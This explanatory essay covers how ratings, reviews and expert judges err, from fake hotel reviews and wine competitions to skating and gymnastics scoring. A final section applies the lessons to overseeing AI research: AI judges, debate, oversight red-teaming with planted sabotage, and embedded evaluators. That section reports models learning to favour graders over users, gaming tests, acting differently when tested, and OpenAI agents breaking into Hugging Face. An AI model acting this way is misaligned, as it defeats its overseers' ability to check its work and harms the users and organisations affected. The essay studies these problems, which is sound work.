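### The influence of the first vote

People who rate something online can usually see earlier ratings. A high score may attract more high scores, but good quality also attracts them, and ordinary data can't separate the two effects. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor separated them with an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, so they could compare similar comments that differed only in their early score.

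The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* reports that an artificial positive vote on a comment made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. If 50 in 1,000 readers would otherwise have voted for the comment, 66 would do so after the artificial vote. Artificial negative votes had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected them. By contrast, the grant reviewers at Harvard moved their scores towards invented low scores as well as high ones.

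The effect may be smaller for product reviews. Voting on a comment takes one click, whereas someone whose new kettle leaks has good reason to ignore earlier buyers' praise. Even on the news site, the effect depended on the topic.

### Fake reviews

A business can also write the first reviews itself. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, estimated how often hotels do this by comparing reviews of the same hotels on two sites, so they did not need to identify individual fakes. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site.

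The researchers expected the most fake reviews from independent hotels with small owners, which keep all the benefit and have no chain's reputation to lose. These hotels might praise themselves or criticise their neighbours. The invented figures below illustrate the comparison for fake criticism.

| Share of reviews with one or two stars | Expedia | TripAdvisor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated hotels | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
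| Hotels next to a small independent | 14% | 27% | 13 points |

TripAdvisor's users may be harsher, which would explain the gap in the first row. Hotels with neighbours may also be slightly worse, which would explain the difference between the two Expedia figures. Neither explains why the gap is five percentage points wider in the second row, a difference of six reviews for a hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews.

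The researchers' estimate from the real data was also six. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, and a hotel next to an independent with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. Independents with small owners also had about seven more fake positive reviews than chain hotels with large owners. These are differences between groups of hotels, so the total number of fakes could be higher.

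The extra praise might be genuine if TripAdvisor's users like small hotels more than Expedia's do. In its response to the study, TripAdvisor mentioned what travellers had told it about personalised service and value, according to PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews*. But that preference wouldn't explain why the hotels next door got worse reviews.

Seven fake five-star reviews barely change the average rating of a hotel that already has many genuine reviews. If 113 guests give it an average of 3.8 stars, the fakes raise that to 3.87. If only ten guests have reviewed it, with the same average, the fakes raise it to 4.29. Consistent with this, Luca and Zervas, in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), found that restaurants on Yelp were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Yelp's software had filtered out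 about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. That is only a rough guide to the number of fakes, because such software can remove honest reviews and miss convincing fakes.

### AI-written reviews and the law

Detecting fake reviews by their wording is hard for software. Mayzlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Ott and others, who paid people to write fake hotel reviews and found that genuine reviews gave more specific details about the layout. But the paid writers had never visited the hotels. An owner knows the layout and can now have a language model use it to write a hundred different reviews. Expedia's rule should still deter many forgers, because they would have to pay for a room even though AI makes the reviews much cheaper to write.

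Regulators have pursued fake reviews since at least 2009, when the cosmetic surgery company Lifestyle Lift agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims that it had posted fake reviews of itself. In 2012 Britain's advertising regulator ruled that TripAdvisor must stop claiming that its reviews were honest, real or trusted. The law has since become stricter. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. A British ban followed in April 2025, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The British law also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. Sites already have records that can help detect them, such as who booked a room or opened ten accounts in a day, while a regulator would have to request those records.

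### Do the stars match expert tests?

*Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon ratings of 1,272 products with scores from Consumer Reports, which tests products. Of two products, the one with the higher user rating had only a 57% chance of doing better in the tests, where guessing would give 50%, according to *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2016). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. User ratings also did not predict resale prices.

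One reason is that many products had too few ratings. Suppose two toasters average 4.4 and 4.2 stars from 25 buyers each, and buyers' ratings of the same toaster have a standard deviation of 1.2. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.34, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The researchers found that shoppers trusted an average based on few ratings as much as one based on many.

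Ratings are also biased. Expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than other products with the same test scores, so buyers seem to have rated the brand as well as the product.

The study drew three published replies, which the researchers answered in *Star Wars* (2016). Simonson asked whether performance in laboratory tests matters. Winer and Fader considered the results neither insightful nor important, and Kozinets pointed out that the study covers only a small part of what consumers experience. The basic finding has held up. In *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (2018), Köcher and Köcher also found that user ratings correlated poorly with Consumer Reports scores.

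Simonson's objection is most convincing for products that people buy partly for comfort or looks. A buyer who loves a pair of headphones isn't wrong just because a laboratory rated another pair higher. But the study also included smoke alarms, bike helmets and children's car seats. Most owners of a smoke alarm never have a fire, so their ratings can only reflect how easy it was to install and whether it gave false alarms.

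### When the buyer never learns the quality

Economists call a product such as a kettle an *experience good*, because buyers learn its quality by using it. With a *credence good*, buyers may never learn the quality, even after using it. Medical advice is often a credence good. A patient who recovers doesn't know whether the treatment worked or the illness passed on its own, and one who gets worse doesn't know whether a better doctor could have helped.

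Patients still rely on ratings. *Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction* cites a survey of 1,000 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic, in which 75% said they would choose a doctor based on ratings alone and 88% said they would avoid a doctor on the same basis.

McGrath, Priestley and colleagues (2018), in *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians*, compared patients' ratings with the opinions of other doctors. They collected 223,715 reviews of 41,104 American physicians, of whom 1,142 were on a list of top doctors chosen by their peers. Overall, patients rated the listed doctors no differently from the rest, but ratings did differ in four specialties, including family medicine and paediatrics.

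Being chosen by other doctors may reflect fame more than skill, but studies with other measures of quality have also found no link to online ratings. Surgeons who often perform an operation tend to have better results, so Segal, Sacopulos and colleagues (2012), in *Online Doctor Reviews*, used the number of operations as a stand-in for quality. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* reports that they found no correlation between this number and surgeons' ratings, and that another team found none between ratings and malpractice claims. All these measures are crude, so the studies could have missed a modest relationship.

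Patients can judge whether a doctor listens, explains things clearly and spends enough time with them. These things matter, and in Canada doctors with poor communication scores later had more upheld complaints. But pleasing a patient can conflict with treating them well. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold may get five stars for a useless treatment, and an AI system trained on users' approval could similarly learn to give answers that please users but don't help them.

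Differences in medical skill can also be too small for patients to notice. Among American hospital doctors, those in the top quarter by examination score had about three fewer patient deaths per 1,000 stays than those in the bottom quarter. Reviews leave out the patients who died, and if one doctor from each group each treated 100 patients, the expected difference would be 0.3 deaths.

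## Wine, music and judged sports: do expert judges agree with themselves?

Organisers can easily test a wine judge's consistency by serving two glasses from the same bottle, because the judge can't recognise the second as a repeat. A referee who receives the same paper twice will probably remember it. Taste or training may explain why judges differ from each other, but not why one judge gives the same wine two different scores within a single tasting.

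### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics, owned a small winery in California. He wondered how wines like his could win gold at one competition and fail at others, according to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*. The organisers of the California State Fair's wine competition let him test their judges, 65 to 70 each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted 30 samples in one sitting, three of them from the same bottle.

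Hodgson (2008) reported in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* that about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores that ranged from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which may be partly because the scale gives every wine below bronze the same result.

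The most consistent judges in one year were unremarkable in other years, so their consistency was probably luck. If each of 70 judges had a 10% chance of looking consistent in any given year, about seven would look consistent each year, but on average fewer than one would do so two years in a row. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* describes a test that accounts for such luck. Few judges at a major competition passed it, and many of those who failed had long careers in the wine industry.

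Tasting 30 wines is tiring, and a light wine may seem thin after a heavy one. Judges might do better with fewer wines and longer breaks, but wineries that enter a competition depend on how its judges perform under actual conditions.

### Gold at one competition, nothing at the next

In a second study, Hodgson (2009) followed more than 4,000 wines through 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of these also got no award from another competition. A wine's chance of gold at one competition appeared independent of whether it had won gold elsewhere.

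Pure chance can produce figures like these. Imagine that all wines are equally good, and that every competition gives gold to a random 12% and nothing to a random 35%. Among wines that enter five competitions, the share with at least one gold will be

1 − 0.88⁵ = 47%

About 84% of these will also have won no award at another competition. The example uses percentages that fit the real figures, so the match proves little by itself.

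The independence of gold medals across competitions is stronger evidence of luck, but it doesn't show that every award is random. Judges were more consistent about poor wines, wineries may enter only wines they think are good, and competitions may favour different styles.

A winery can exploit this luck by entering more competitions. In the example above, one entry gives a 12% chance of a gold medal, and five entries give a 47% chance of at least one. The winery can print that medal on the label and, as with ratings shopping, buyers see only the best result.

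The organiser of the Los Angeles County Fair's wine competition dismissed the findings as "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. As a remedy, *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) proposes adjusting for differences in how judges use the scale, then placing wines in separate classes only where the differences between them are statistically significant. The adjustment corrects for a harsh judge, but not for one who gives the same wine a bronze and then a gold.

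### The disadvantage of playing first

At the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, one of the most demanding contests for young musicians, jurors don't discuss the candidates. They vote individually and anonymously, and points from one round don't count in the next, as the jury's chair explains in *Jury Talk*. These rules prevent a persuasive juror from swaying the others, but they don't prevent errors that all the jurors share.

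One such error concerns the order of performance. In the piano finals of the Queen Elisabeth competition, two finalists played on each of six evenings, in an order drawn at random before the competition began. If the order didn't matter, pianists from every evening should have done equally well on average. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996) found that those who appeared first were less likely to rank near the top, while those who played on the fifth day were more likely to.

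The finalists have one week to learn a concerto composed for the competition, which is also new to the jurors. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, suggests that jurors become less severe as they get used to the piece. The University of Aberdeen's *Play it again Sam?* quotes the economist Tim Barmby, who says that early performers are less likely to win piano competitions in general, and that ice skating has the same trend. If the pattern also occurs where the music is familiar, getting used to the piece can't be the whole explanation. Judges may also hold back their highest marks early on in case a better performer follows.

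### When a prize makes the career

Pianists who rank highly at the Queen Elisabeth competition go on to more successful careers. The jury may have recognised the best pianists, or the high rank itself may have brought them concerts and recordings. Ginsburgh and Van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the random order of performance to separate the two explanations. An early slot lowers a pianist's rank without making the pianist less talented. If pianists with early slots also have worse careers, the rank itself must affect careers.

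The data cover 132 finalists from eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. Ginsburgh reports two measures of success: how many of three record catalogues listed the pianist, and the total of ratings from twelve critics. As a hypothetical example, if performing early lowered pianists' rankings by three places on average, and critics later rated those pianists seven points lower, each place would account for about 2.3 points.

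| Estimated effect of ranking one place higher | Simple comparison | Using performance order and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogues listing the pianist (0–3) | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Critics' ratings (0–48) | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The second column also uses gender, because women ranked lower in the finals. This weakens the result, since being a woman could affect a pianist's career in ways unrelated to the ranking. The higher estimates in the second column are also odd. Talent should raise both rank and success, so removing its influence should lower the estimates. The difference may be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval for the critics' ratings runs from about 1.0 to 3.7.

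If the effect is real, a juror can't point to the winners' careers as proof that the jury chose well. The same problem arises with citations to papers in famous journals and with the output of funded research.

Ginsburgh also compared prizes with later reputations. In 18 of the 31 years from 1950 to 1980, the Oscar for best picture didn't go to the film that critics' lists later ranked highest. Of 14 Booker Prize winners, three had more new editions than their shortlisted rivals 11 to 20 years later, and nine had fewer. A book picked at random from a shortlist of five would have more new editions than all four rivals about three times in 14. The winners' weak showing is more striking because winning a prize should help a book's reputation, although the number of editions is a crude measure of literary quality.

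### What juries see and what audiences like

The psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay, who trained as a pianist, tested how much juries rely on what they see. The Strad reports that 1,164 volunteers, some of them professional musicians, received recordings of the three finalists from each of ten international competitions. *How we judge musical performances*, published by The Incidental Economist, quotes Tsay as writing that novices picked the real winners at high rates from silent video, and that both novices and experts judged quickly by what they saw.

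This doesn't prove that juries ignore the sound. Three finalists at a major competition all play very well, so small differences in sound may be hard to hear in a recording, while differences in stage presence remain obvious. Silent video might be much less useful for telling a finalist from a pianist who failed in the first round. Musicians who move expressively may also play expressively.

Borowiecki, Asmat and Law (2023), in *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?*, found that winning an audience prize predicted victory in later competitions, but being the jury's first choice did not. This may be because jury winners enter fewer competitions afterwards, or only harder ones. Women and competitors from the host country were less likely to be the jury's first choice, but no less likely to win the audience prize.

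### Scoring by elements

In 1708 the French critic Roger de Piles tried to make judgments of art more systematic. He scored 56 painters from 0 to 20 on composition, drawing, colour and expression. Ginsburgh gives the scores for two of them:

| | Composition | Drawing | Colour | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rembrandt | 15 | 6 | 17 | 12 |
| Michelangelo | 8 | 17 | 4 | 8 |

De Piles didn't add up each painter's scores. If we do, Rembrandt wins by 50 to 37, but if drawing counts three times as much as each of the other qualities, Michelangelo wins by 71 to 62. Two critics could therefore agree on all eight scores and still disagree about who was the greater painter. A fixed set of weights would settle the disagreement, but any error in the weights would then affect every verdict.

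Figure skating has moved to such a system. Until the early 2000s, each judge gave two marks out of 6. These marks served only to rank the skaters, and the skater whom most judges ranked first won. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair by five judges to four. The French judge said she had been pressured to vote for the Russians as part of a deal, but later denied it. The Canadians were then awarded gold medals as well.

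Under the system that followed, specialists identify each jump, spin and step sequence, and a published table gives its base value. Judges grade how well the skater performed it, now from −5 to +5. Suppose a jump has a base value of 8 points, each grade point is worth 10% of that, and nine judges give 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Without the highest and lowest grades, the average is 2.43, so the jump earns 8 + 2.43 × 0.8, or 9.94 points. Judges also give separate marks for broader qualities such as composition.

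Some evidence suggests that narrower questions leave less room for bias. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) reports that the economist Eric Zitzewitz found skating judges favoured their compatriots more in ice dancing and in marks for artistic impression than in marks for technical merit. But a points table rewards only what it lists, so skaters have good reason to plan their programmes around it.

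### Secret votes and traded votes

After the 2002 scandal, skating's governing body stopped revealing which judge gave which marks, so that nobody could check whether a judge had kept a deal. Outsiders could no longer check individual judges either. Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions from before the change with 23 from 2002 to 2004 and found that favouritism towards compatriots had increased, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*. Other rules changed at the same time, so secrecy may not be the only cause. Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's scores, and the sport began naming its judges again in 2016.

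Who appoints the judges may matter as much as secrecy. In an earlier study, Zitzewitz found signs that skating judges traded votes, while ski jumping judges tended to offset their colleagues' national bias. Biased judges were less likely to be chosen for the Olympics in ski jumping, where a central body selected the judges at the time, but more likely in skating, where national federations selected them.

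In October 2026, Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026) reported that the International Skating Union would discuss letting skaters challenge judges' marks.

### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

Krumer and colleagues studied freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow and each judge gives one overall score from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five judges' scores. Since then, panels have had six or seven judges, and the highest and lowest scores don't count.

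Dropping the highest and lowest scores limits how much a biased judge can change the result. Suppose five judges give a run 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and the sixth, who is from the skier's country, thinks it deserves 82. If the sixth judge gave it 95, an ordinary average would rise from 82 to 84.2, but the average without the highest and lowest scores would rise only from 82 to 82.5.

The researchers also tested whether judges became less biased under the new rule. They compared the compatriot judge's score with the other judges' scores for the same run, so the quality of the run couldn't explain the difference.

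| Extra points from a compatriot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Men's finals | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Women's finals | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Krumer and colleagues conclude that the rule made judges more sincere, but the evidence is only suggestive. Across all runs, the bias was no longer statistically significant after the change, but the fall in bias was not significant either, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.57 points to a rise of 0.09. The bias fell significantly in the men's finals but hardly changed in the women's. A year after the new rule, the sport introduced an automatic alert for scores far from the rest, which may also have discouraged bias.

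The judges' names and scores were public throughout, but that alone had not removed the bias. Publishing an analysis of the scores may do more. According to *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018), racial bias among professional basketball referees in the United States disappeared after a study found it, probably because of the attention.

### How gymnastics grades its judges

Mercier and Heiniger designed the statistics that the International Gymnastics Federation uses to monitor its judges. A gymnastics judge deducts points from 10 for faults listed in a rulebook. The federation can't know the exact mark each routine deserved, so the method instead uses the median of all available marks, including those from any later video review.

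Judges differ more over poor routines than over excellent ones, and more on the pommel horse than on the vault. The method therefore divides each judge's error by the typical error for that apparatus and standard of performance:

marking score = (judge's mark − median mark) / typical error

Suppose the typical error is 0.3 for a routine worth 5.0 and 0.1 for one worth 9.6. A judge who gives each routine 0.3 too much gets marking scores of 1 and 3. The overall score is the square root of the average squared score:

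√((1² + 3²)/2) = 2.2

A perfect judge would score 0 and a typical one about 1. The federation uses the results to give judges feedback and to choose the best for major events such as the Olympics.

The federation had hand-picked some judges as "reference judges" and given their marks more power. In the data, which came from 21 competitions between 2013 and 2016, these judges were no more accurate overall than the others. Mercier and Heiniger recommended ending the extra power.

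Scoring judges against the median mark can penalize a judge who is right. A judge who sees a bent knee that most of the panel misses gets a worse marking score than the rest, unless enough marks from a video review move the median. Judges who can see one another's marks can also improve their marking scores by copying. An earlier study cited by Mercier and Heiniger found that gymnastics judges did adapt their marks to the rest of the panel when they could see the other judges' marks.

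## Which features of these institutions could be used to judge the work of AI systems

AI systems now propose experiments, run them and write up the results, and someone has to decide whether to believe the conclusions. Bodkin and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result, but the definition doesn't require that person to understand the work.

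The judge of an AI system's work may be a person who knows less than the system does, or a weaker AI model that people trust more, and neither has a set of correct answers to check the work against. Researchers have proposed AI versions of many of the procedures that referees, courts and examining boards use, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses a scalable oversight protocol in production. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small experiments.

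### Ten judges that make the same mistakes

Getting a third referee can take an editor weeks, but a company can have ten AI models mark the same research report in minutes and average their scores. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If any two judges' errors correlate at c, the average of k judges has

c + (1 − c)/k

of a single judge's error variance. For independent judges c is 0, so ten of them leave 10%. If c is 0.6, ten judges leave 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 64%, and even a thousand would leave just over 60%.

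Choosing different judges can help more than adding similar ones. Suppose errors correlate at 0.6 between models from the same company and at 0.2 between models from different companies. Averaging the scores of two judges from different companies leaves 60% of a single judge's error variance (0.2 + 0.8/2), slightly less than the 64% left by ten judges from one company. Five judges from each of two companies leave 44%.

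The formula leaves out any leniency that all the judges apply to every work, and AI judges have shown a lot of it. The four most lenient OpenAI models in Verma and Landrum's test each rejected fewer than 2% of the manuscripts, so fewer than 8% can have received a rejection from any of them. If human reviewers rejected a third of the same manuscripts, at least a quarter of the manuscripts were rejected by the humans but accepted by all four models. A vote among the four models would have corrected almost none of these. The other two OpenAI models accepted papers at close to the human rate, so models from one company don't always share a fault.

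Agreement among AI reviewers is easy to produce. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*APRES*, 2026) applied the design of the NeurIPS experiments to AI reviewers and concluded that their system was reliable. But the two NeurIPS committees consisted of different people with different training, while two committees made up of copies of one model are more like a single referee who reads the paper twice with no memory of the first reading. Their agreement shows that the model is consistent, but it may be making the same mistakes each time.

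Planted errors can show how far two judges' mistakes overlap. Suppose two models each miss 40% of the errors in a set of papers. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 16%. If they actually both miss 30%, the correlation between their misses is

(0.30 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.58

A company could run this test before choosing its judges and pick those whose missed errors overlap least. But a mixed panel isn't always better than its best member. In the planted-error test by Zubeldia and colleagues, the system that combined several companies' models found the most errors in astrophysics papers, while GPT-5.5 alone found more in machine learning papers.

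### Debate before a weaker judge

In a lawsuit, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *AI debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to create the same incentive. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. The more likely the judge thinks a debater's answer is, the higher that debater scores.

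Suppose one debater claims that a trial shows a drug works, and the other replies that the analysis left out patients who stopped taking the drug. The judge may be unable to assess the whole trial but can check how many patients the main table includes. A debater has less to gain from a false claim when its opponent is likely to point out such a flaw.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that earlier experiments measured the wrong thing. Those experiments mostly tested whether judges were more accurate after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer assigned at random. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer.

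A judge's accuracy can also be misleading when the AI systems are honest. On the researchers' mathematics questions, one model chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever it said would be very accurate without providing any oversight.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much an AI system gains by telling the truth. They take the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it, and subtract the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the system argues for the false one. The invented figures below show how this measure can favour a different method than accuracy does.

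| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's belief in the true answer when the system argues for it | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Judge's belief in the false answer when the system argues for it | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Advantage of telling the truth | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Judge's average belief in the true answer, if the adviser is honest 95% of the time | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The judge does better with the adviser than with the debate as long as the adviser is nearly always honest. But an adviser who lies still often persuades the judge, so training a model to be persuasive would do little to discourage lying. Lying reduces the chance of persuading the judge much more in the debate.

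In their own experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 mathematics word problems from a set written for schoolchildren. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, and the debaters were mostly stronger models, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate favored the correct answer more than any other method they tested, and this advantage grew when the debaters were more persuasive. Giving the judge a single argument for one side worked no better than letting it answer alone. Letting the judge question a single adviser worked worse than either, perhaps because the adviser had more chances to mislead it.

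Longer debates made no significant difference, nor did having the debaters speak at the same time instead of taking turns, as earlier experiments had also found. The researchers suggest that extra rounds may help only with harder problems, which is plausible, since a school mathematics problem has few steps to argue about.

These results are encouraging but cover only one weak judge and questions with known answers. The models also argued for false answers because the researchers told them to, and a model that deceives without being told to might argue differently. Debate seems least promising for the fuzzy questions that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, such as what a set of experiments implies, because the dispute may not depend on a single point that the judge can check. If both debaters are copies of the same model, neither will point out a mistake that both miss.

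### An appeal for the losing model

A developer could also let a model appeal when the judge rejects its work. Shavell argues for appeals on the assumption that losers who know the court was right won't appeal, because appealing is expensive. A model has no legal bills, so it might appeal every time. To discourage this, the developer could deduct points for failed appeals. If a failed appeal loses one point and a successful one earns two, appealing raises the model's expected score only when the chance of success is above one in three.

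Letting authors appeal would correct only wrongful rejections. When a judge wrongly accepts work, its author has no reason to appeal, so the developer would need to give an opponent that right, as in a debate.

The second judge would also need new evidence. In Garrett's study, appeal courts upheld the convictions of innocent people after reading the same misleading trial record. A second AI judge that reads the same report could fail in the same way, but one that reruns the code might find that the report is wrong.

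### Planted faults for overseers

Godlee and Schroter planted errors in medical papers to test referees. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar test that Chan and others proposed for AI companies, called *oversight red-teaming*. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research at the company, for example by spoiling an experiment, and check whether the company's usual monitoring catches the sabotage.

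Such a test needs many attempts. A monitor that misses 10% of faults still has a 4% chance of catching 30 out of 30 (0.9³⁰), so a perfect score on 30 faults can't rule out a miss rate of almost 10%. A perfect score on 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. A company can run 300 such trials on an AI monitor overnight, though the *BMJ* would have struggled to find referees for that many.

Even a perfect score applies only to the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of, and a model told to cheat may choose cruder methods than one trying not to get caught. For these reasons, Chan and others also propose tracing real defects back to the reviews that missed them. This avoids artificial faults, but the company learns about the weakness only after something has gone wrong.

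### Oral examinations for the people in charge

People can also approve AI work without really checking it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that human review may exist in name only if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In the leading open-source AI projects they analysed, the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell. Fewer comments could mean the code had improved, but Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well.

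Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which resemble the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, who may not use AI during the meeting. Together, the people questioned must thoroughly understand the design and how it works in practice, and be familiar with the analysis of the results. They don't have to explain the model's behaviour more deeply than researchers in the field generally can.

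If they fail, they must stop developing that work until they can explain it. Until then, no one can release anything that depends on it. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal.

Auditors can check only a sample. If a team doesn't understand 10% of its work, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one piece it doesn't understand. If it doesn't understand 1%, the chance is only 18%. The audits would probably detect widespread ignorance but could easily miss a single dangerous change, unless the auditors knew where to look.

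One meeting may also be weak evidence about a team's other work, just as one patient was a poor test of an intensive-care doctor. Researchers who understand an experiment can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The audits might do more good by changing behaviour beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more carefully.

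### Scoring by rubric

A *rubric* divides a judgment into separate criteria, as in figure skating, where judges score each jump and spin. An AI judge might mark a research report separately on its method, statistics and clarity. Separate criteria make judges more consistent, but they also give the system being judged a list of things to optimise.

Zhao and colleagues, a team mostly from Meta, built a system that first finds a rubric and then uses it to improve papers. One AI model proposes criteria, and another scores papers on them. A statistical formula uses the scores to predict how many citations each paper will have a year after becoming public. The first model revises the criteria to make the predictions more accurate, and the cycle repeats. On a set of 26,707 machine-learning papers, the average prediction error with the resulting rubric was 19.6% lower than with the next best method.

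An AI model then rewrote papers to raise their scores on this rubric, with instructions to change only the presentation and not the experimental results. Human experts preferred the rewritten version 79% of the time.

This shows that an AI system can make experts think better of a paper without improving the research. A judge who meant to mark the science would have given extra credit for the writing. The result is still good news for authors who write badly, and the clearer papers may deserve more readers.

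The danger grows when a system can try many versions. Suppose it writes 100 drafts and submits the one with the highest score. If the drafts' true quality and the judge's errors are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1, the winning score will be about 3.5 points above average, half from real quality and half from the judge's errors. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.2, the winning score will still be about 2.6 points above average, but real quality will contribute only 0.1. As when an issuer shops for ratings, choosing the highest score turns random errors into an upward bias.

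Training goes further, because the system learns from past scores how to earn high ones from the judge. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a model for outputs that a grader scores highly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which, as this training progressed, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's request. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a company reports good scores on tests of a model's behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to game the tests. Scores could then rise faster than quality, as Filippas and colleagues found with ratings in an online labour market.

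A developer can make a rubric harder to game by changing it or keeping part of it secret. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the rubric is any good.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside certifiers can inspect what they certify. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that every audit system gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outside evaluators of AI have usually had much less access.

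Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests often came too late, shortly before release. By then, a company may already have used the model internally for months. The model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

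This argument became more urgent after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says that testing a finished model couldn't have prevented the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

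In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports.

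OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes assessments by four organisations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the people controlling them, and METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

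| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Publication | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
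| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

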